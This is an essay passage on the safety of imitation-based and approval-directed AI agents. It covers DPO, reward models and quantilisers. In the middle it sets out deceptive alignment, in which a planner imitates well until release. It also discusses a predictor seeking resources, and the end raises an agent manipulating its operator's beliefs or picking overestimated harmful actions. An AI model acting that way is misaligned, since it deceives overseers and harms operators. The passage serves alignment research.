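The first step is plausible, and the second is almost certainly true of any real system. The third depends on which errors survive training. Suppose a learner is choosing between two models of the driver, one in which he plans to the end of the week and one in which he plans forever. Leaving out the limit makes the second model 20 bits shorter, and each extra bit halves a model's initial probability, so the unlimited model starts out about a million times more probable. But if the limited model gives his actual choice a probability of 0.9 wherever the two disagree, and the unlimited model gives it 0.5, each such choice shifts the odds toward the limited model by a factor of 1.8. After 24 of these choices, the limited model is more probable.

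So a simplicity bias does little harm where the recordings distinguish the two accounts. It matters more in situations the recordings do not cover, such as the first time the agent has access to a large amount of money.

Michael Cohen put a stronger version of this reply to Krueger. If the operator were a planner who would take over the world to achieve some goal, his recorded behaviour would look very different, so a good predictor should discard that hypothesis immediately. Krueger called this a very good argument but was unsure how decisive it was. He pictured a neural network that learns in leaps. It might first discover planning in general and only later learn the limits and shortcuts of human planning, and it might be dangerous in between. This would require the half-trained network to be capable enough to do harm and to have some way of doing it, and developers seldom put a half-trained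 network in charge of anything.

Krueger also acknowledged that the approximation might be good enough for its mistakes to be harmless, and that designers could restrict the learner to models that don't plan.

### Would the planner have goals of its own?

Cohen later examined this family of arguments with Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They begin by observing that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept its extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of anyone. They think this puts the burden of proof on people who expect such an outcome.

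That argument seems fair for an imitator that copies people well. It doesn't cover lesser harms that people do commit, such as fraud, and it assumes the imitation stays accurate in situations unlike those in training.

Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments, four of which concern planning or goals inside the imitator. One of these, from a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, is that predicting a person well may involve deciding what to think about next. A component that makes such decisions needs a goal, which here is accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources, so the component might try to seize them.

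Cohen and Hutter answer that this component only needs a model of how its choices affect the prediction it is working on. It may also contain a great deal of information about the outside world, since it helps predict people who live there, but its choices have no visible effect on that world until the computation finishes. A model that included such effects would need an extra connection unsupported by evidence, and nothing would lead a learner that favours simple explanations to add it. This argument is convincing for a predictor trained on a fixed set of recordings, but less so if developers continue to train the system by letting it act, because its outputs then affect what it observes next.

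They respond to Krueger's argument by saying that a predictor has to account for all its training data, so it would be odd for it to predict that people act like people in most situations but like perfect optimisers in a few. They add that even very thorough human work, like agonising for hours over the wording of a paper, is easy to distinguish from taking over the world to make sure the paper is good. This answers the extreme version of the argument, in which the imitator learns perfect optimisation. It is a weaker answer to Krueger's own example of a planner that is human in every respect except that it looks too far ahead.

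Yudkowsky also argued in 2023 that anything able to simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must contain the ability to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter accept that an imitator may contain human-style reasoning, which they describe as "a bit lazy", but see no reason for it to contain the unlimited kind. They point out that a reasoning subroutine only returns a plan to the rest of the program. A subroutine that works out how a person would get computers built by sending e-mails and paying suppliers does not itself send any e-mails.

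The second point is less reassuring about an act-based agent than it seems. Such an agent does what it predicts the operator would do, so if the subroutine correctly works out his plan, the agent will carry it out. People are safe only to the extent that his plan is safe and the agent has predicted it correctly.

The last of the four is deceptive alignment, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. In this scenario, the network contains a planner with its own aim. The planner understands that training will change it if the network imitates badly, so it lets the network imitate well until developers release the network. Cohen and Hutter note that the original examples involved reinforcement learning, and they object to extending them to imitation for two reasons. First, the planner would need to believe that it will still exist after the next update, a belief that doesn't improve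 predictions of people. Second, the planner's only job during training would be to approve the output of the part of the network that imitates. Approving everything automatically would work as well, so training should gradually put the planner's parameters to better use. Similarly, a network trained to identify both pictures and music will get worse at music if its developers stop training it on music.

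I would put the weight the other way round if forced to choose between the two objections, but neither is conclusive.

Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the objection about parameters depends on how the network is built, and they do not call it conclusive. One difficulty for the objection about beliefs is that language models learn from text that discusses how developers train language models. A network could learn the relevant facts from that text, although it would still need some reason to apply them to itself.

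Neither side of this dispute denies that a good imitator models how people think. Cohen told Krueger that if imitating a human did not produce some kind of planner, something would have gone very wrong. Cohen expected the planner to be weak and cautious, because people are.

### How much of the person the copy has to include

Wei Dai raised a different worry with Cohen, that imitation may require too much knowledge of people. An agent with a goal needs to model people only as closely as the goal requires, but an imitator has to reproduce everything that affects the operator's actions, including irrelevant habits and the memories that a particular picture brings back. Dai asked what an imitation would do if someone asked about its childhood and the training data didn't cover it. It might make up a plausible answer, but it would then have to remember that answer.

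Cohen thought that a good enough imitation would have such memories, even though the events had never happened to it. He also thought that a person's task and usual approach to it explain most of what they do, so a predictor's remaining errors would mostly concern quirks, which are safe to get wrong. He didn't worry much about moderate errors about values either, because a model of a human would have to be extremely wrong to show complete indifference to human life. For unfamiliar situations, he proposed an imitator that hands the decision to a real person whenever it expects to learn more than a set amount from the answer.

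Some errors come from missing information about what the operator saw. Say that he checks a traffic report at breakfast, and on the one morning in five when it mentions a jam, he leaves early and tells the office that the roads are bad. The recordings show when he left and what he wrote, but not the report. An imitator will leave early on one morning in five, chosen at random. In the recordings,

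P(jam | he left early) = 1

but for the imitator's own choices,

P(jam | it left early) = 0.2

If the agent treats its early start as evidence of a jam, four out of five of its messages to the office will be false. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, call this an auto-suggestive delusion, in which the model takes its own actions as evidence for observations that nobody made. A better model of the operator's mind would not supply the missing traffic report, but it could help the agent recognise that it lacks the operator's reason for leaving early.

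### When the machine cannot match the person

An agent that copies its operator is appealing because it never does anything the operator wouldn't do. *Against mimicry* argues that real systems can't guarantee this, because a machine that is superhuman in many respects may still be unable to match a person in others. Where it can't match the operator, its behavior depends on how it approximates him.

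The block-stacking robot, which can succeed only slowly, shows how badly this can go. One standard measure of the difference between the robot's behaviour q and the human's behaviour p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) log (q(x) / p(x))

The human fails 5% of the time, so a robot that always fails scores log(1 / 0.05), or about 3. If it ever stacks the blocks slowly, the score is infinite, because the human never does that. Reversing p and q doesn't help, since failure is still the only human behaviour the robot can reproduce. Even with a perfect model of the human's mind, the robot would still get its best score by failing.

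*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a similar problem in a video game, where a human player sometimes collects a star but the agent can't learn to do so. The classifier learns that any player who collects a star must be human, so the agent spends its time trying to collect stars. It may end up with very few points even if it could have scored as well as the human.

Christiano proposes that the operator and the agent meet halfway. The operator still has to complete the task, but he tries to do it in a way the classifier will label as the agent's, while the agent tries to pass for him. In the game, he would look at what the classifier had learnt and stop collecting stars. He could stack the blocks slowly, which gives the robot a success it can copy. This scheme doesn't reward the agent for results in the world, so the operator still chooses how to achieve the task.

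The agent can learn only what it and the operator can both do in the same way. If the operator can only walk and the agent can only crawl, the agent won't learn to move at all. The operator also has to understand the classifier well enough to fool it, perhaps with help from AI assistants. This shifts some of the modelling from the machine to the person, who has to know what the machine can do. Cohen thought the proposal did no better than ordinary imitation, and might combine the disadvantages of imitation and approval.

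### From imitation to approval

The problem becomes harder to avoid in Christiano's amplification scheme. In the imitative version, the new agent learns to give the answers that a team of a person and copies of the current agent would give. As the team becomes more capable, it will eventually produce answers that the new agent can't reproduce, and the agent's closest imitation of a brilliant answer may be useless. Christiano said this case was his main reason for writing *Against mimicry*.

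It also seems to be the main reason he and Ought, a research organisation that tested such schemes with human participants, moved towards approval. If the team scores answers instead of supplying them, a clumsy but correct answer can score well even though the team would never have written it. William Saunders, who worked on these experiments, gave the more practical reason that approval was easier to study with people.

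Some researchers disagreed with the change. Dai suggested that the team could simplify its answers for the new agent, as a teacher does for a child, and make them harder only while the agent kept up. Hubinger preferred imitation because researchers know that perfect imitation would amount to a large tree of people consulting one another. Nobody knows what an agent that maximised approval would do, and human judges can be fooled. Christiano thought researchers would have to fix weaknesses in the judges anyway, because a competitive system has to search for actions that score well.

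### What language models show

Language models provide some evidence about inexact imitation because developers first train them to predict the next word in human writing, which is behavioural cloning on a very large scale. Developers usually then train assistants on people's ratings and on tasks with checkable answers, so a finished assistant is not a pure imitator.

Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, agreed that an exact imitation of a good person would be as safe as that person. He saw this as an advantage over training for results. If you reward a program for solving Rubik's Cubes, you can check that it solves them, but you can't rule out that it also does something else, such as secretly making the computer's memory send mobile-phone signals. An exact copy of an honest programmer wouldn't write such a program.

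Yudkowsky doubted that this advantage would survive inexact copying. He thought a copy of Christiano that differed only in being five IQ points lower would be fine, but one that people merely couldn't tell from a human might do any harm that people can't detect. He also thought that imitating someone exactly takes more ability than outperforming them. Beating the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku is easier than imitating his play well enough to deceive a scholar, and a person who is far cleverer than a pocket calculator still can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Yudkowsky therefore called it "a pretty huge ask" for an imitation to stay both clever and good, and he expected any system that managed it to be dangerously powerful already.

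Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible. He hoped to train imperfect imitations that might make mistakes in many places but would not work towards anything harmful.

In 2022, two years after the language model GPT-3 came into use, Christiano wrote that progress in language modelling had made Yudkowsky's view look much less plausible. It seemed to him that people would get inexact imitations that did useful work and mostly agreed with common sense about what one ought to do, well before these systems were powerful enough to be frightening. He did not consider the matter settled. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replied that good behaviour in a weak system gave him little confidence about its stronger successors. Another commenter pointed out that people often say lying is wrong and then lie, and that a faithful imitator will learn to do both.

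Christiano's evidence counts against the claim that useful imitation must come after dangerous capability. But it doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's concern about harms that people can't detect, since it comes from behaviour that people looked at and found acceptable.

Christiano also distinguished systems that plan because they are imitating people who plan from systems that imitate people because imitation serves a goal they have. He thought existing language models were clearly closer to the first kind, because it was much easier to get them to solve a problem by having them imitate a person solving it than by making the solution necessary for predicting what someone would say. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, expected this to change eventually. A complete description of a brain is very long, so a learner biased toward short explanations might settle on a general reasoner that works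 out what people are like from how they evolved and how they live. She thought such a reasoner would need goals of its own, but found it very believable that language models had not reached that point.

Looking inside the models gives more direct evidence. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read a user's apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal states of a chat model. When they edited those states, the model's answers changed accordingly. The edits showed that the model used this information, which the classifiers alone could not have shown. Nobody had built in a component for representing users, so this is good evidence that implicit models of people can arise from training on text.

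Chen and colleagues, however, found representations of attributes rather than preferences. A model that represents somebody as a wealthy man of sixty may suggest the faster route because wealthy men of sixty in its training data tended to take it. To show that the model represented his wish to save time, an experimenter would have to find an internal state that tracked this wish across different situations. Editing that state should then change the route, the choice of train and the length of the answers together, without changing how the model represents his age and income. A mind model would also have to represent what he believes, for example that the bridge is still open.

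## Can an approval-directed agent work without a model of its rater?

An approval-directed agent chooses actions based on ratings that its operator has not given and mostly never will give. In Christiano's original definition, the agent estimates how the operator would rate each option and compares the estimates. These could come from a component built to predict ratings or from a general system that has also learned about people. An agent might also skip the estimates and rely on habits shaped by past ratings.

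### Three places to keep the prediction

In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano supposes that a black box does the hard work and asks what the programmer would still have to write. He considers three kinds of box.

The most convenient box answers questions in plain language, so the program can query it about how Hugh, the overseer, would rate each action open to Arthur, the agent. Nobody has to build a model of Hugh, because the box's knowledge of him is mixed in with the rest of its knowledge. The designer can replace Hugh with a wiser overseer by rewording the question, but the designer also has to specify what Hugh knows. Christiano's question supposes that Hugh "understood the current situation", which could mean that he has read the same reports as Arthur or that he knows all the facts. Hugh could rate the same action very differently in the two cases.

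A "math intuition module" is at the other extreme. It gives probabilities only for exact statements, such as that a certain algorithm returns a certain output. It has no concept of a person, so the designer has to define Hugh's considered approval as an algorithm. This gives the agent an explicit description of its rater, although it can only guess what that description implies. Christiano had written such definitions but was hesitant about them. He expected real machines to share some human concepts and lack others.

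The last box can only learn from labelled examples. Arthur then works as follows:

1. He keeps a probabilistic model of what he will observe and how much approval each action would get.
2. He takes the action with the highest expected approval and records what happens.
3. Hugh may enter a rating for any action at any time, including actions that Arthur did not take.
4. Arthur updates his model and starts again.

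If Arthur is clever enough, he learns that "approval" means whatever Hugh will later enter. To predict that, he also has to predict his own behaviour, since Hugh's entry may depend on what Arthur does now. Christiano would not have used this design where the stakes were high. He suggested supplementing the examples with further facts about approval, gradually moving towards an explicit definition. There is also far less data about what a user approves of than about cause and effect. Christiano was cautiously optimistic, but one of his main concerns was whether examples would be enough or whether an agent needs to share a vocabulary with its programmers.

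With any of these boxes, Arthur compares predicted ratings. But Christiano pointed out that no agent can do this for every step, because working out whether Hugh would approve involves steps of its own, such as moving a number between two registers. At some level the program just carries out its next instruction or follows a rule of thumb. Its designers may have chosen the rule because it leads to actions that Hugh approves of, but the program can follow it without predicting his approval. In principle, an agent could run mostly on such rules.

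### What the bridge case shows

Christiano's bridge example shows what such rules would have to capture. Hugh gives 1 to the better action and 0 to the other. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will hold.

| Action | Rating if the bridge is sound (99%) | Rating if it is weak (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive across | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
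| Stay put | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

Arthur drives, although few people would accept a 1% chance of falling into a river to save some time. He has predicted Hugh correctly, but these ratings reflect only how often an action is best, not how bad it is when another action would have been better.

Christiano offers two repairs. In one, Hugh gives a rating of 1 to the action that was best given what Arthur knew. Driving then gets a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe, so here staying gets 1 whether or not the bridge would have held. This requires Hugh to model Arthur, and Christiano says the job is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities he is considering.

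The other repair, rating by the stakes, leaves little room for error if the scale runs only from 0 to 1. If a safe crossing gets 1 and a collapse gets 0, Arthur stays put only when the deduction for needless caution is below 0.01. With a deduction of 0.005, as before, the expected rating is 0.99 for driving and 0.995 for staying put. An approval predictor that is typically wrong by 0.02 can't reliably tell these apart, and such errors matter more when an agent searches through many options. Hugh can widen the gap by rating a collapse −100, which lowers the expected rating for driving to −0.01. Christiano thought Hugh should probably use both repairs.

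Arthur's choice also depends on what he thinks Hugh knows. If Hugh has only the evidence that Arthur has, he will consider staying the best action and give it 1. Let q be the probability, in Arthur's view, that Hugh knows the truth, and suppose that an uninformed Hugh always prefers staying. Then, under the original rating rule,

E[drive] = 0.99q

E[stay] = 0.01q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.99q

Arthur drives if q is greater than about 0.505, so a change in q can change his decision even if the bridge, his evidence about it and Hugh's rule all stay the same.

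An agent can still make the right prediction here without representing Hugh's knowledge. If Hugh has always rated crossings afterwards, when he knew how they turned out, a predictor fitted to his ratings will give driving about 0.99. If he has always rated them beforehand on Arthur's evidence, it will give driving about 0. Either predictor works as long as Hugh's circumstances don't change. But if he used to read the engineer's report before rating and has stopped, the fitted predictor will be wrong until enough new ratings arrive, whereas an agent that tracks what Hugh has read can adjust immediately.

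The original rule also discourages Arthur from asking. If Hugh knows the state of the bridge, he always considers one of driving or staying better than asking him, so asking gets 0 every time. An overseer who wants his agent to consult him therefore has to rate its actions based on what the agent knew at the time.

### Learning a rating or learning a habit

Researchers who train agents with human feedback have built both kinds of design. In TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published in 2009, a person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval. The agent fits a function H(s, a) to these signals and then follows nearly the same rule as Arthur:

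choose the a that maximises H(s, a)

It does not plan further ahead, because it assumes that the person has already taken the later consequences into account.

COACH, which James MacGlashan and colleagues published in 2017, has no such function. It uses each signal f to change the parameters θ of the agent's policy directly:

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇ log π(a | s; θ)

Here α is the step size, and the gradient ∇ gives the direction that makes the action more likely. Suppose the agent on the full server deletes old logs with a probability of 0.7 and compresses them with a probability of 0.3, and a single parameter controls the balance. It deletes some logs and the operator signals −1. With α = 1, the probability of deleting falls to about 0.63, but the agent stores no record that the operator disliked the deletion.

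COACH shows that an agent can act on past approval without an approval predictor, but such an agent can't estimate how an action would be rated. A TAMER agent can predict a rating for uploading the logs to a storage company, perhaps a bad one, if it can describe the upload in terms its rating function accepts. A COACH agent has only some tendency to upload the logs.

COACH still relies on an assumption about the rater. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* classifies the feedback in TAMER as value and the feedback in COACH as advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues argued that people's feedback depends on what the agent is currently doing. For example, an operator might praise the agent the first ten times it compresses the logs and say nothing the next thirty times, because he now expects it. If an agent counts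 praise as 1 and silence as 0, the average rating is 0.25, and the agent may switch to an action that got 0.5 on a few early attempts. COACH treats the silence as "no better than usual" and leaves the policy unchanged. It does better because its designers built a fact about human raters into the learning rule.

Leike and colleagues objected to both kinds of feedback for a different reason. The operator needs to know roughly what the best behaviour is to give either kind, and in particular which of many actions deserves credit for a good result. They preferred to train a reward model on his judgements of outcomes and leave the agent to work out how to get good ones. With a separate reward model, he also doesn't have to give feedback on every interaction, and developers can later replace the agent with a more capable one. If the agent does something bad, developers can check whether the reward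 model rated it highly or the agent failed to do what the model rewards.

This assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues gave yes-or-no questions as an exception, since anyone who can judge whether "yes" is correct can already answer the question. They thought the assumption holds again if the person also wants an explanation.

### The reward inside a language model

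Developers of language models face the same choice. They show people pairs of answers to a prompt and record which answer each person prefers. In the two-stage method, they first fit a reward model r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the answer, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage. A parameter β sets the strength of this constraint.

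Rafailov and colleagues removed the separate reward model in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Their method starts from a formula for the best policy under a given reward, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

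r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from another's. Developers can therefore adjust the policy until its log ratios predict the raters' choices, without fitting a reward model.

Here is how this might look for the server, with β = 1 and the prompt-only term left out.

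| Answer | Probability before training | Probability after training | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the old logs | 0.70 | 0.45 | −0.44 |
| Compress the archive | 0.10 | 0.35 | 1.25 |
| Ask colleagues | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

These rewards imply that a rater would prefer compressing to deleting with probability σ(1.25 + 0.44), or about 84%. The trained policy still deletes more often than it compresses, because it strongly favored deleting before training. An agent that followed Arthur's rule with the same implicit rewards would compress every time. So the policy contains information about approval that it doesn't fully act on, and extracting that information also requires the reference policy.

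The log ratios also can't show whether the rater thinks all the answers are good or all are terrible. A separate reward model has the same limitation if developers train it only on comparisons, because adding 100 to every reward for a prompt doesn't change any comparison. Hugh's ratings from 0 to 1 contain this information.

The implicit reward also does not prove that the policy models anybody. The formula gives a reward for any policy that keeps some probability on every answer, even a randomly altered policy, and that policy will be the best one for that reward. Evidence that the implicit reward models the rater would have to show that it predicts the rater's choices, preferably between answers that were not in the training data.

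### Why a separate reward model seems to help

*Direct Preference Optimization* reported results similar to or better than existing two-stage methods. It left open how well the resulting policy would perform on unfamiliar inputs compared with one trained on an explicit reward function. Later comparisons mostly favoured the two-stage approach, and *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) investigated why.

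In theory, training a policy directly on raters' choices leads to the same policy as training it through a reward model. Swamy and colleagues prove this for cases where the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions and training finds the best solution (with a further condition when there is a reference policy). A reward model can't contain more information about the raters than their choices do, so using one can only lose information.

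The experiments compared the methods on writing summaries. The reward model and the policy started from the same trained network and learnt from the same human choices. Direct training used direct preference optimisation on those choices. In the two-stage version, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and the policy was trained on these new pairs with the same optimiser. The language model GPT-4o judged the final summaries. The two-stage version won 10 to 12 percentage points more often, whether training used all the human choices or only a fraction of them. A round with the reward model also improved a policy that had already had direct training, without any new human judgements.

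Swamy and colleagues then looked for an explanation and found that the separate reward model predicted unseen choices better than the policy's implicit reward did. They doubted that the gain came just from having more training samples, since nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly helped. The gain also did not depend on the variety of the human data, because the reward model still improved the directly trained policy when all the data came from a single source.

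They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. An example they give while discussing a different hypothesis, a maze, shows how judging and doing can differ. A few successful paths are enough to learn that a good path reaches the exit without going through a wall, but learning a policy directly requires knowing which way to turn in every cell. The two-stage method first learns the simple rule and then only has to consider policies that do well by it, while direct training has to learn the more complicated policy from the same data.

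If this explanation is right, the reward model's advantage should disappear when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. When the researchers asked for summaries of only two words, the advantage shrank to about one point. They also scored summaries by their overlap with a particular human-written one. A judge has to know that reference summary to score this way, and anyone who knows it can write it out. The reward model gave no advantage in this test.

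The evidence is good for summarisation, but it covers only that task and one family of models, and most of it comes from another language model's judgments. Swamy and colleagues say only that they failed to refute their explanation.

If they are right, a separate approval predictor helps more when the agent's actions are larger. When Arthur only chooses between deleting and compressing, his task resembles the two-word summaries, and a predictor may add little to a policy trained directly on Hugh's choices. A predictor should help more when Arthur writes a twenty-page report, because judging the report is much easier than writing it.

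The experiments also suggest that this predictor can be fairly crude. A reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as one of the same size. Raters' approval of summaries seems to depend on fairly simple features, which is some support for Christiano's view that rough predictions will do. But the human choices came from many people, so the reward model learnt what raters tend to like, and the result is little evidence about tasks where approval depends on what one particular rater believes. Groups can even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which a Bradley–Terry reward model can't represent because it gives each answer a single number.

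### Does a capable agent need a world model?

An agent without an explicit model might still have to contain an implicit one to perform well. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for models of the agent's environment. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities don't change over time. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

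Under these assumptions, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can work out how its environment behaves. If P is the probability that some action leads from one state to another, they can estimate it with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses a series of choices that resemble bets. Suppose restarting a crashed server works 70% of the time. The agent can press button A and then try to have at most k of 100 restarts succeed, or press button B and try to have more than k succeed. The button it presses first shows which outcome its policy treats as more likely. As k rises from 0, a perfect agent switches from B to A at k = 70, which gives an estimate of (70 − 0.5) / 100 = 0.695. The goal has 201 subgoals, two for each restart and one for the button. For an agent with δ = 0.1, the formula guarantees an error below 0.05.

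The theorem holds however the agent was built or trained, so it covers agents built without an explicit world model. Richens and colleagues tested the extraction method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For goals of depth 50, the extracted model's average error fell from 0.157 to 0.034 as the agents' training experience grew from 500 to 10,000 steps. The method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. But these agents planned with a model they had learnt, so the experiment does not test whether agents without an explicit model acquire one.

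By contrast, an agent that only has to achieve the best immediate outcome needs to know only which action is best. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices reveal nothing about the size of any of the probabilities. If it compresses the logs because that is more likely than deleting them to free enough space, the chances of success could be 90% and 80%, or 20% and 10%.

Arthur, too, looks only one step ahead, since he picks the action with the highest expected rating. He needs to know only which action that is, which fits with COACH working without ratings. But the main theorem still applies to him, because it depends on what an agent can achieve and not on how it chooses. Hugh thinks about long-term consequences before he rates, so Arthur may become good at long tasks by following Hugh's ratings. If he becomes good at enough of them, his policy must contain a model of the environment.

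### Does the theorem reach the rater?

An agent can have a model of its environment without having a model of its rater. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with two better-known problems. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their theorem derives a world model from a policy and a goal. Because it takes the goal as given, it can't show that the agent knows what its operator wants.

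The operator could still be part of the environment. If the environment's states include his replies, and the agent is good at tasks that depend on them, one could recover the probability that he says yes to a given question. That is an act predictor, which doesn't include his reasons. The assumptions also fit people badly. An agent can't see what its operator believes, and his reactions change over time. The agent also can't always return to an earlier state, for instance after deleting the only copy of his files.

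*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the requirement that the agent sees the whole state and allows it to choose at random. But δ must be below ½, because an agent that tosses a coin between two goals can do at least half as well as the best agent and reveal nothing. This version might seem to cover hidden states such as the operator's beliefs.

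However, the goals in this version are still about the hidden states. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. An agent observes its ratings, so it could be very good at getting high ones while its policy contained nothing about the beliefs behind them. The theorem would apply to an agent that could reliably bring about a sequence of particular beliefs in its operator, provided that those beliefs met the other assumptions. Such an agent would need a model of how the operator's beliefs change, but it would be a skilled manipulator, and carrying out approved actions doesn't require that ability.

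Offering bets could still reveal what Arthur assumes about Hugh. Under the original rating rule, but with a chance of collapse of p instead of 1%, Arthur drives if q(1 − p) is greater than ½. If he crosses bridges with a risk of up to 17% and avoids more dangerous ones, q must be about 0.6, so he thinks it 60% likely that Hugh knows the truth. This inference assumes that Arthur maximises his expected rating. An agent that had learnt from past ratings to avoid bridges with a risk above 17% would make the same choices. An experimenter could distinguish the two by telling the agent that Hugh has not seen the engineer's report this time and checking whether it still drives across.

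## What happens when an agent searches for the actions it predicts will be approved

A predictor of ratings can be right on average and still be wrong about the action the agent chooses. An approval-directed agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating, which may be high because the action is good or because the predictor has overestimated it. An imitation-based agent samples from its predictions, so it may take some actions slightly too often and others slightly too rarely, but it doesn't seek out the overestimated ones.

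### How a search selects errors

Suppose an agent can take any of 1,000 actions, and its operator would rate every one of them 0.6. The agent's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. If it picks an action at random, its prediction for that action will be right on average. If it picks the action with the highest prediction, it gets the largest of 1,000 errors:

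E[error for the chosen action] ≈ 3.24 × 0.1 ≈ 0.32

The agent expects a rating of about 0.92 and gets 0.6. With ten actions to choose from, the average overestimate is 0.15, and with a million it is 0.49. Searching more actions therefore increases the overestimate, even though the predictor is no worse.

This doesn't harm the operator, because all the actions are equally good. Searching can even help despite the errors. If the true ratings also varied with a standard deviation of 0.1, about half of the chosen action's apparent advantage would be real, and its true rating would be about 0.23 higher than that of an action chosen at random.

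The danger is greater when the predictor is much less reliable about some actions than others. Suppose 990 of the actions are familiar ones that the operator would rate 0.7, and the predictor's standard error on them is 0.02. The other ten are strange ones that he would rate 0.1, and the standard error is 0.4 because he has never rated anything like them. The highest predicted rating among the familiar actions will be about 0.76. There is a 39% chance that at least one strange action has a higher predicted rating than that, so the agent will choose a strange action 39% of the time, compared with 1% for an agent that chose at random.

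In a comment on Christiano's Arbital post about act-based agents, Ryan Carey said he thought an agent that optimises would run into "unforeseen maxima", which are actions that score best for reasons the designers never considered, and that these could easily be catastrophic. He accepted that actions close to acceptable ones might also be acceptable if the agent draws them from something like the distribution of human actions.

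Yudkowsky objected, as Christiano reported in the same comments, that the predictor might conclude that the operator approves of whatever maximises expected utility, but get his values or his way of making decisions slightly wrong. The agent might then kill him because the mistaken theory recommends it. Christiano replied that it would be a comically bad prediction that the operator would approve of this, so they disagreed about how hard it is for a machine to notice that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain.

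That reply concerns how often the predictor makes such mistakes, but Carey's worry remains even if they are very rare. If the predictor misses a fatal flaw in one plan in a million, an agent that samples from ordinary human behaviour may never come across such a plan, but an agent that compares a billion plans will have about a thousand such plans to choose from.

### Staying close to what the operator would do

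One remedy is to search less hard. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser in 2015. It starts from a base distribution, such as a prediction of what the operator would do, ranks the actions by predicted rating, and samples from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so

expected harm from the quantiliser ≤ (expected harm from the base distribution) / q

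In the example with ten strange actions, let the base distribution be a random choice and q be 0.1. Even if the predictor ranked all ten strange actions highest, the agent would take one of them at most 10% of the time. With the errors given in the example, it takes one about 0.6% of the time, compared with 39% for the agent that maximises.

This guarantee depends on the base distribution being safe. If the operator himself would do something disastrous one time in a thousand, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 might do it one time in ten. Choosing q is also difficult. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked David Lindner of Google DeepMind whether the 99th percentile would be safe. Lindner said researchers don't yet have a good understanding of how to implement quantilising or how well it would work.

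Developers of language models often rely instead on the penalty for departing from a reference policy. With this penalty, the best policy multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(rating / β). In the first example, with 1,000 equally good actions and β = 0.1, the average overestimate falls from 0.32 to 0.1.

But this penalty does not limit how much more likely a single action can become. Suppose all actions deserve the same rating, but the predictor rates one of them 2 points too high. If the operator would take that action one time in a million, the agent multiplies its odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million, and takes it almost every time. If the designers confine predicted ratings to the range from 0 to 1, the factor is at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the agent takes the action at most about 2% of the time.

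*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends both limiting how far the policy drifts and changing the reward itself. Weaker optimisation doesn't fix an unreliable reward, and a better-shaped reward may still fail under very strong optimisation. All these methods also limit what the agent can gain. The closer it stays to its operator's habits, the fewer good actions it will find that the operator would not have taken.

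### Approving the steps of the search

In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano grants that an agent maximising Hugh's approval might find and take an action that Hugh rates highly because he doesn't understand it. His more ambitious answer is for the agent, Arthur, to choose its internal steps by approval too. Arthur would perform a calculation because Hugh would rate that step highly, and not just because it helps Arthur get a high final rating. Hugh would not approve of searching for actions he is likely to misjudge, so Arthur would not search for them.

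Christiano later described on Arbital two ways to organise such an agent:

- The agent chooses every internal step for its effect on V(a), the operator's considered approval of the final action a.
- Each internal step i has its own function Vᵢ, which ranks the possible ways of taking that step.

He preferred the second arrangement where designers could achieve it. But he noted that backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network, can be seen as a set of simple rules of thumb for how Vᵢ relates to V. If those rules are too crude, the designers may get the first arrangement by default, though he did not think that would be a serious problem.

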